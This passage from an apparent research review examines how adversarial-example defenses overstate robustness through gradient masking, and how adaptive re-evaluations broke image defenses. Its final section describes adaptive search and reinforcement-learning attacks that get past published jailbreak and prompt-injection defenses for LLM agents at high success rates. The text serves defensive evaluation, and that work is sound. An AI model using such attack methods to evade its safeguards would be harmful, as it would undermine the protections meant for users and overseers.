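where x_FGSM(θ) is the image that FGSM produces using the current weights θ. This loss is close to zero if no allowed change produces a high loss. It is also close to zero if harmful changes exist and FGSM picks a harmless one, which the paper calls a degenerate minimum. A sufficiently flexible network can reach either solution, and the training loss does not distinguish between them.

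"Ensemble Adversarial Training" tested the network that Kurakin and his co-authors had trained with the least-likely-class attack. On an ordinary Inception v3, one step of that attack produced 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach. On the adversarially trained version, it produced 7%. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), unlike those in defensive distillation, which vanish. But they were a poor guide to where the loss was high.

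The paper introduced an attack that avoids these misleading gradients. The attack uses half of the permitted change to step in a random direction, then computes the gradient at the new point and uses the other half to follow it. The table gives error rates with a bound of 16/256. Both networks misclassified 22.0% of ordinary images.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
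|---|---|---|
| One step (the training attack) | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Strongest transferred attack | 51.2% | 40.8% |

On the adversarially trained network, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient. Transferred attacks also succeeded more often than the white-box attack used in training, which is a common warning sign of gradient masking.

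Training had made the attack itself weaker, rather than only teaching the network to recognize the attack's images. When Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images on the trained network and showed them to an undefended Inception v4, the error rate was 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for images made on the ordinary Inception v3. They relate this to reward hacking, in which an agent maximizes its formal objective through behavior that its designer did not intend.

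Nobody intended this masking, so optimizing a score based on one attack can be enough to produce it. We can't tell from these experiments how often research projects produce masking too. Gradient descent adjusts millions of weights using the exact derivative of the attacked loss, so it can exploit a weakness in the attack directly. A researcher, human or AI, tries far fewer changes, and may know about masking and check for it.

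An MNIST network trained on the improved one-step attack classified over 90% of images correctly under the random-step attack, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

The paper's remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the attacked images from other trained networks. Those networks stay fixed, so gradient descent cannot make their images weaker. With three such networks, the highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but the error rate under the one-step training attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. Anyone who ranked the two methods by error under the training attack would have rejected the one that better resisted transferred attacks. Neither method stopped white-box iterative attacks.

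### Catastrophic overfitting

The same failure can happen suddenly, late in an apparently successful run. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a bound of 8/255. It correctly classified 85.18% of ordinary images but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

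In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed the same kind of network through training. Around the 23rd pass through the training images, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. An evaluator who compared the two attacks early in training would have correctly concluded that FGSM was a good substitute for PGD, but that would no longer have been true after further training.

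To see what had changed, they measured gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random change within the bound. The cosine is 1 if the gradients at the two points have the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. FGSM finds the true worst case when the gradient is constant throughout the allowed set. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

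Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure even in a network with one layer of four filters, trained with a bound of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues found a fix that took little compute: starting FGSM from a random point inside the allowed set. With a step of 10/255, this raised accuracy under PGD to 46.06%, although a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%. They suggested that the random start helped by exposing the network to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disputed this, arguing that a random start also makes the average change smaller, and that the gradient is more accurate over short distances. When they shortened the FGSM step to 7/255 without a random start, they got 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same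 as the 45.60% they got with one. The random start raised the largest bound at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at a bound of 10/255, accuracy fell to 0% again.

One-step training can produce real robustness at perturbation bounds below the point where it fails. Wong and colleagues used an exact solver, which accounts for every allowed change, to prove that a small MNIST network trained with random-start FGSM was robust on 96.8% of test images at a bound of 0.1. The PGD measurement was 97.53%, less than one percentage point too high.

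### Training against PGD

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with a bound of 8/255. The table gives its accuracy.

| Training | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network with no measured robustness to PGD scored highest under FGSM. The PGD-trained network scored much lower under FGSM but kept most of that accuracy under a 20-step attack.

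PGD is harder to mask because it measures the slope at several points, starting from a random one. A misleading gradient at the original image is not enough to stop it, and the loss would have to mislead the search along most of its path. Mądry and his colleagues also gave a theoretical reason, based on Danskin's theorem. If δ* is the allowed change with the highest loss, then under suitable conditions

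$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

A weight update computed on the worst-case image also lowers the worst-case loss. The conditions for this do not hold exactly for neural networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The argument depends on the attack coming close to the worst-case perturbation δ*, which a one-step attack is not guaranteed to do. Even two steps may be too few. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw catastrophic overfitting with two-step PGD at larger perturbation bounds.

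In the table, training against PGD lowers accuracy on ordinary images by about eight percentage points compared with ordinary training. The network also has to be large, because some small ones trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label. Training is also slower, because each attack step requires another gradient computation. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, 7-step PGD training took 68.8 minutes and reached 50.69% accuracy under PGD, while random-start FGSM training took 12.2 minutes and reached 46.06%. Researchers kept trying to make one-step training work because it was so much faster.

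PGD training can also mask gradients for attacks outside its threat model. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel, and its first layer learned to threshold the pixels. When they attacked this network with a limit on L2 distance instead, PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at a distance of 4.5, which is enough to change what digit the image shows. An attack that used only the network's output labels showed that it was much less robust than PGD had indicated.

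### Masking in TRADES

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that also runs a multi-step attack at every update. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ(x) stands for the network's output probabilities. The cross-entropy CE is the usual loss on ordinary images. The KL divergence measures how much the output changes when an attacker alters the image, and β weights that term.

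Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES training sometimes masks gradients by chance. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, varying only the random seed. They then tested the networks with PGD and with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. One of the four, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. The table gives the accuracy of two runs.

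| Run | Ordinary images | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable run is more accurate than the other run on ordinary images and under PGD, but about half as accurate under AutoAttack. The two runs differ only in their random seed, and a researcher who kept the one with the better PGD score would have kept the one with masked gradients.

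Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight percentage points higher than under Square Attack. At their default settings, with β = 3, this happened in 7 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 at β = 1 and none at β = 6. They argue that the network can overfit to the attack's particular changes because the attack and the training both act on the difference between two outputs, not on the correct label. In some epochs, training accuracy was even higher on attacked images than on ordinary ones, as happens with label leaking.

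Some runs recovered without help. To correct the others during training, Li and colleagues propose monitoring how much further the loss could still rise, judging by the gradient at xᵏ, the point where the attack stopped:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\big\rangle$$

A value near zero means the attack has converged. A large value means the gradient still points to a higher loss elsewhere in the allowed set, so the attack stopped too early. When the value exceeds a threshold, the method adds random noise to the training images.

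### Current remedies for one-step training

Remedies for catastrophic overfitting mostly change the attack or the loss. *SORA* (2026) describes methods that add random noise, penalize abnormal adversarial examples or adjust the attack's step size during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for low gradient alignment, which prevented catastrophic overfitting at every bound they tested, up to 32/255, but tripled the training time. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a version of FGSM that takes 2% longer than the original. It reaches 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack when a noisy start and a consistency term are added.

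Results can still vary widely between runs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reprints benchmark results for ELLE, a method designed to prevent the collapse. ELLE averages 32.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 percentage points across seeds.

Pan examined why training does not reverse the collapse. While training a ResNet-18 with FGSM, Pan saved both the current weights and a running average of past weights every 100 batches. The averaged weights stayed robust while the current ones collapsed. Pan then measured the network at points on a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its value. Gradient descent therefore has almost no slope to follow back to the robust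 weights. A weak multi-step attack can also miss the collapse. Under three-step PGD, accuracy rose to 86% on a network that ten-step PGD broke.

Pan's remedy uses a stronger attack that is not part of the training loss. After each pass through the data, the program measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than eight percentage points below its best value so far, the program resets the weights to their running average. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually collapse too, so Pan combined it with a new one-step method. Four runs of this combination had a mean accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. A run took about half as long as PGD training. Without the reset, two of the four runs collapsed and mean accuracy fell to 29.1%.

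Four successes are weak evidence of reliability because, by Pan's calculation, they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The validation check can also miss a collapse. In one run of the underlying method, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images while the network lost its robustness on the test images, and Pan knows of no validation measurement that would have detected this.

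## Re-evaluations of published image defenses

Training experiments show how masking arises, but not how often it has inflated the results of published defenses. To find out, researchers have re-attacked defenses that other people had designed and tested. Three studies between 2017 and 2020 at least partly broke 30 of the 32 defenses they covered. The 32 were not a random sample, so the meaning of the count depends on how each study chose its targets.

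### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

By 2017, some researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting adversarial examples instead of trying to classify them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Some were extra neural networks trained to recognize attacked images. Others checked for unusual statistics in the image or in the classifier's inner layers, or relied on blurring the image or randomizing the classifier.

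In the first test, the attacker did not know that a detector existed, but six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had reported. One detector, which takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of the images from simple attacks such as FGSM. The best copy that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the images from the attack that had broken defensive distillation, and it wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images.

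In the second test, the attacker had the weights of both the classifier and the detector. To fool both at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single function with an extra class for rejected images:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i\le N\\[2pt] \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i=N+1\end{cases}$$

Here N is the number of ordinary classes, Z_F(x) contains the classifier's logits, and Z_D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. If the highest ordinary logit is 10 and the detector's score is 0.2, the extra class gets 12, so G assigns the image to it. If the score is −0.1, the extra class gets only 9, and G keeps the classifier's label. Any image that G puts in an ordinary wrong class has therefore fooled both networks, and a standard attack on G can search for one. This search succeeded every time against a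 detector that had caught 98% of the first test's attacks on MNIST. The average L2 change was 2.31, compared with 2.05 on an undefended network.

Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they tested. They concluded that five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the detectors was responding to a quirk of MNIST. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. Standard attacks change those pixels slightly, and the detector was picking up the difference. On CIFAR-10, where the picture fills the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary and attacked images.

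The most resistant detector ran each image through the classifier many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and rejected the image if the predictions varied. Attacking the merged function did not work well, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner then averaged the attack's loss over several randomized copies of the network, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distortion, but the changes were still imperceptible. They called this the only detector they had not completely broken. If they had stopped at their first adaptive attack, they would have reported a much stronger defense.

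Carlini and Wagner wrote their own versions of seven of the ten detectors because the designers had not released their code, even after the two contacted them. An error in one of these versions could make the original detector look weaker than it is.

### Nine defenses from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues came closest to a complete sample. They examined every defense accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They excluded two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Of the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, their attacks defeated six completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly.

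The other two defenses both used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.031. Cascade adversarial training, by Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, makes adversarial examples on one network with an iterative attack and adds them to the training data of a second. Na and colleagues had claimed 16% accuracy at a bound of 0.015, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. The claim was accurate because Na and colleagues had already used a strong attack, but the defense was weak, since the network of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70% at the same bound.

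Two teams whose methods were defeated had reservations about the test. One team's method flags adversarial examples by how far they lie from neighboring inputs. The team said it had not intended the method as a defense, although its paper reported that the team's own adaptive attack failed to evade it. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without an adaptive attack, by making high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone. Leaving this method out would change the count to six of eight.

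The second method was image quilting, which rebuilds each image from patches of clean ones. Its designers said it might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how the quilting worked. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim than one of white-box robustness.

### Thirteen defenses, mostly with adaptive tests

Designers of the earlier defenses had often made little effort to break them. Tramèr and colleagues reported that this had changed by 2020, as the share of new defenses with an adaptive evaluation had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and then to nearly all. They selected thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, choosing ones that clearly illustrated an idea and skipping any that seemed likely to fail in the same way as another. They published their results for all thirteen.

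Twelve of the thirteen defenses were for images and one was for speech recognition. All were less robust than their designers had reported, and most were no better than an undefended model. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of them. The perturbation bound was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defense | Designers' attack | New attack | Main problem with the designers' attack |
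|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Too few steps |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable gradients |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | No averaging of gradients over random choices |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 44% | Averaged finished attacks, not gradients |
| Asymmetrical training | 30% | 11% | Wrong objective |

**Ensemble diversity** trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, so that a single change to an image is less likely to fool them all. The original evaluation included many attacks, but three were closely related, and each of the three took only ten steps, with a step size of one tenth of the bound. A pixel starting at its original value could therefore reach the edge of the allowed range only if all ten steps went in the same direction.

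Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the defense that should mask gradients, so they started by strengthening PGD. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and repeating the attack three times for each image brought it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily distorted image, one the network already misclassifies, and works back toward the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

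With **error-correcting codes**, each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the classifier picks the class whose expected answers match best. The designers' graph showed almost 40% accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.5, large enough to turn every image solid gray. The designers noticed only that accuracy fell as the bound grew, and took this as evidence against gradient masking.

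The log(exp(y)) step in this defense made its gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unneeded operations and used an objective based on the logits, which reduced accuracy to under 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each, and accuracy fell below 5%.

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected **asymmetrical adversarial training** to withstand attack, and thought its designers seemed to have done everything right. One version has a classifier and a separate detector for each class, so if the classifier's answer is "dog", the dog detector must also accept the image. The designers' attack fooled the classifier first and then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. It could therefore raise the ship detector's score while the classifier's answer was "dog", which doesn't help the image get past the dog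 detector.

For each wrong class, the new attack makes the classifier choose that class and then raises the score of the class's detector. It keeps the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, and extra steps and restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a much stronger attack was unlikely to exist, so part of the claimed robustness was probably real.

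Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that worked on an earlier defense. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and fills them in. Its designers attacked it with BPDA but did not average the gradients over the random deletions. Tramèr and colleagues warned against treating any attack as a template, because for every attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it.

They contacted all thirteen teams before publishing and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve confirmed that the attacks worked, and one did not reply.

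### SABRE and its repairs

SABRE, a defense accepted in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. In its published evaluation, the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time with a perturbation bound of 8/255, compared with 29% for the best earlier defense. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line of SABRE's code and reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

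The line of code applied BPDA to the filter. The filter was already differentiable, so BPDA replaced a good gradient with a poor approximation. Removing BPDA alone brought accuracy on MNIST below 5%, and running 100 attack steps instead of 7 brought it to 0%.

The published results already contained two warning signs. Accuracy was about 93% at a bound of 0.5, and on a set of speech commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD. GPT-4 identified both problems after Carlini gave it a checklist for evaluating defenses and an image of the paper, and directed it to particular passages or figures.

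Carlini's paper includes the designers' reply. By "adaptive attack" they had meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and they considered attacks designed specifically against SABRE outside their paper's scope. They also excluded attacks that don't use gradients from their threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them. On the result at a bound of 0.5, the designers accepted the theory but pointed out that an attack may not find the changes that the theory predicts. This is correct, but it means the 93% reflected a failed search, not robustness.

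The designers then released three repaired versions. The first rounded each pixel with a function that was meant to be differentiable, but its gradient pointed away from adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding, and the attack succeeded every time on a CIFAR-10 model he had trained with the designers' code. On MNIST, where this version turned every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. A 2017 paper had reported an even lower attack success rate, 13%, for rounding alone.

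The second repair rounded pixels to eight levels, so the gradient was zero and accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack, restored it for the final test, and measured 0% accuracy. The third repair had no rounding, and PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. When he reversed PGD's steps, accuracy fell to 4%. The designers had acknowledged the first break, but despite several requests they did not check the adversarial examples from the last break.

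### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defense that was better motivated and came with more evidence. They noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the network's intermediate layers still mostly represent a dog. Their classifier looks at noisy copies of the image at four resolutions and takes a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax rescales these predictions and uses a middling score for each class, such as the third-highest, so one fooled layer can't override the others.

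"Ensemble everything everywhere" cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and aims to build an "anti-Goodhart ensemble" that resists gaming. It reports about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. Attacks on the model also produced recognizable pictures of the target class, as attacks on robust models often do.

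In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that two existing tests would have revealed gradient masking. The first, a plot of the loss, showed large spikes, mostly caused by the random noise. For the second, they retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of these examples.

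They trained the defense with its published code, which gave 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The larger models behind the 72% figure were not public. They then strengthened the attack one step at a time:

1. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%.
2. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and transferred the images to the real defense. Accuracy fell to 32.6%.
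3. Averaging gradients over the random noise brought it to 27.5%.
4. More steps, more averaging and a different loss brought it to 11.3%.

When an image counted as broken if either this attack or a second one succeeded, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The final figures each come from 100 test images, so sampling error is only a few percentage points, far too small to explain the drops.

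These are corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero because its attack could exceed the 8/255 bound, as Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the bound from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255 after 20 rounds, more than half the full range of a pixel. The attackers acknowledged the mistake. In the new version, one program saves the adversarial images and a separate one checks them against the original data.

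Fort also disputed how weak the defense was. He measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the model under attacks that stayed within the bound, though he called this result preliminary. Zhang and colleagues tested a different version, so their 14% doesn't contradict his figure. Both figures are less than half the accuracy originally claimed.

He also objected to the threat model, arguing that some successful attacks changed what people saw, so the model's answer was not clearly wrong. As evidence, he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of possible labels, and most people chose the same wrong label as the model. This can't show how common such attacks are, because he used only two images and restricted the possible answers.

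### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Many recent defenses clean an image with a generative model before classifying it. DiffPure, for example, uses a diffusion model. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). As *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out, diffusion models substantially change even clean images, so BPDA with the identity function works much less well on them than on blurring or JPEG compression. Designers who rely on this version of BPDA as their adaptive attack may repeat the mistake of the ME-Net evaluation.

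Some defenses have held up in recent tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports adaptive attacks on defenses that clean images with learned compression. One compression model, Hyperprior, showed typical gradient masking. Two others, which reconstruct more realistic images, lost little accuracy under attack. For one of them, PGD with the true gradients was the best attack or close to it, as expected without masking. At the larger bound of 16/255, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes did better, so there may be some masking at that bound.

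Older methods have failed again in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple cleaning methods for AI agents that work from images of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know the defense and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, accuracy was 39.6% and 12.1%, respectively. The tests covered only 60 pages, but the differences are well beyond the margin of error.

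Some designers now report how far their own adaptive attack lowers a defense's accuracy. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defense for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The designers' attack tries to cause an error while evading the defense's detector, and β sets the weight on evasion. Accuracy on ImageNet under this attack was 39.6% at β = 0, 27.2% at β = 0.1 and 34.7% at β = 1. Too much weight on evasion evidently weakened the attack. An intermediate value of β might lower accuracy further, so 27.2% may still overstate the defense's robustness.

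The same problem has appeared in privacy research, where model inversion attacks reconstruct training images from a trained network. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that defense designers changed the gradients these attacks depend on but kept testing with fixed attacks. Attacks with simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more private information.

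### How the choice of targets affects the count

Researchers who re-evaluate defenses have good reason to pick those that look breakable or come with bold claims. Results that confirm a defense are also harder to publish, because a failed attack may only mean that the attack was too weak. If researchers attacked 20 defenses, broke 10 and wrote papers only about those 10, readers would see 10 successes in 10 attempts, although half of the defenses held.

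SABRE and "Ensemble everything everywhere" illustrate how evaluations go wrong, but they were chosen individually, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The thirteen defenses of 2020 are better evidence because Tramèr and colleagues fixed the list before they knew the results, then reported them all. But they chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the list does not represent the field. The ICLR 2018 study comes closest to measuring a rate, since its selection rule left little to the researchers' judgment, but it covered only nine defenses. If the nine were a random sample of similar defenses, seven cases of masking would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 97%.

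The five main re-evaluations are not independent either, because Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all of them. Other researchers have reached similar results on some of the same defenses. Hosseini and colleagues independently published almost the same attack on one of the thirteen, and Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had begun their own evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" before joining Zhang's team. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) also reports that an ensemble based on image transformations was less robust to adaptive attacks than expected. AI agents now attempt such attacks too, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark for these agents.

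Selection bias affects the overall rate of broken defenses but not the individual breaks, because anyone with the model can check an adversarial example. Fort did this and found images far outside the perturbation bound.

Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that all empirical defenses except those based on adversarial training are eventually broken. The claim can only apply to defenses that someone has attacked again, but it agrees with the ICLR 2018 results, where both surviving defenses used adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also describes adversarial training as still empirically robust, but says it scales poorly to large models.

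A defense may rest on a useful idea even when its published claim is wrong. ME-Net's designers were wrong to report 35% accuracy for the whole defense. But when Tramèr and colleagues removed its pixel-deleting step and attacked only the classifier, they could not push accuracy below 10%, even though the classifier had not been trained on adversarial examples. Training on damaged images had apparently made it slightly robust.

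### Mistakes and deliberate gaming

Most of the inflated results have ordinary explanations, such as too few attack steps, a poor attack objective or faulty code. One of the thirteen teams wrote its own version of PGD without the step that takes the sign of the gradient. The gradient is often tiny when a classifier is confident, so this attack barely changed the input. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% with another, which made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. The team told them it had left out the step on purpose, so it is unclear whether to call this a bug or a bad choice.

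The designers' behavior also gives little sign of cheating. All thirteen teams in the 2020 study shared their code, publicly or on request, and twelve confirmed that their defenses had failed. Designers shared code and answered questions for a 2021 re-evaluation of detectors, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Several teams had published results that revealed the flaws in their defenses, such as high accuracy at a bound of 0.5, which a cheat would probably have left out. k-Winners-Take-All did mask gradients deliberately, but its designers said so openly and presented it as the point of the defense.

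SABRE is the most troubling case. Its designers first told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of the defense and had been left out of the released code by accident. They later told him that a version without rounding matched their original experiments. He points out that these statements can't both be true, and he could not reproduce the published results with the version without rounding. This shows that the account of the experiments was unreliable, but not that anyone meant to deceive. Re-evaluations examine code and results, so they could easily miss careful, deliberate gaming.

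Inflated results can also become common without any cheating. Carlini observes that reviewers find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than one of marginal improvement. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas and test each with the same weak attack. Ninety ideas score 10%, which is accurate, and the other ten happen to mask gradients and score 60%. If conferences accept the ten best results, every published defense will be one that masks gradients.

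## Re-evaluations of jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses

By 2020, nearly every new image defense came with some kind of adaptive test. Designers of language-model defenses mostly did not continue this practice, and instead tested against fixed lists of jailbreaks and prompt injections that had worked on earlier models, or ran a standard optimizer with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues called this worse than the state of adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. They attacked twelve published defenses with methods adapted to each one. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

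Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result for AI agents. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with an attack success rate above 50% against each one.

### HarmBench and AgentDojo

For jailbreaks, Nasr and his colleagues used HarmBench, a set of requests for help with harming the public, such as building weapons or writing phishing emails. A classifier labels each reply by whether it gives that help.

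Nasr and his colleagues used AgentDojo for most of their prompt-injection tests. It simulates an AI agent working with email, calendars, Slack and travel bookings. Each case pairs a task from the user with a task from an attacker, whose instructions are in something the agent will read. The attacker's task is a concrete action, such as emailing a particular address, so a program can usually check whether the agent did it. AgentDojo also measures utility, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes. The benchmark's built-in attacks are fixed templates, but Nasr and his colleagues ran their own attacks on 80 of its cases.

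### Twelve defenses in four groups

Three of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that this text doesn't distract the model from the request. RPO uses gradients to find a passage that makes the model refuse a collection of known jailbreaks, and adds that passage to every prompt.

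Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune the model itself to resist attacks generated with simple rules and optimizers. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other two prompt injections.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate programs that inspect text and block whatever looks like an attack. The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a Google product whose workings are not public.

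Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a secret. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the untrusted text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarize the same data. A tool call that appears in both runs can't come from the user's request, so MELON attributes it to an injection.

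### Four kinds of attacker

All four kinds of attacker (gradient, reinforcement-learning, search and human) follow the same loop. They propose a text, score how close it comes to success, keep the best attempts and build new ones from them. A gradient attack uses the model's gradients to choose which words to change. A reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks, with the score as its reward. A search attack prompts a language model to improve on the best attempts so far, without training the model.

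Nasr and his colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable for text and used one only against RPO. Their reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defense's paper. The search attack could query the defended system up to 800 times per case, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

### Static and adaptive results

The table shows AgentDojo results for three underlying models. Each cell lists the attack success rate (ASR) of a fixed template from the benchmark, then the ASR of the search attack. MetaSecAlign is itself a defended model, so the first row of its column shows its results with no other defense added.

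| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
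| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

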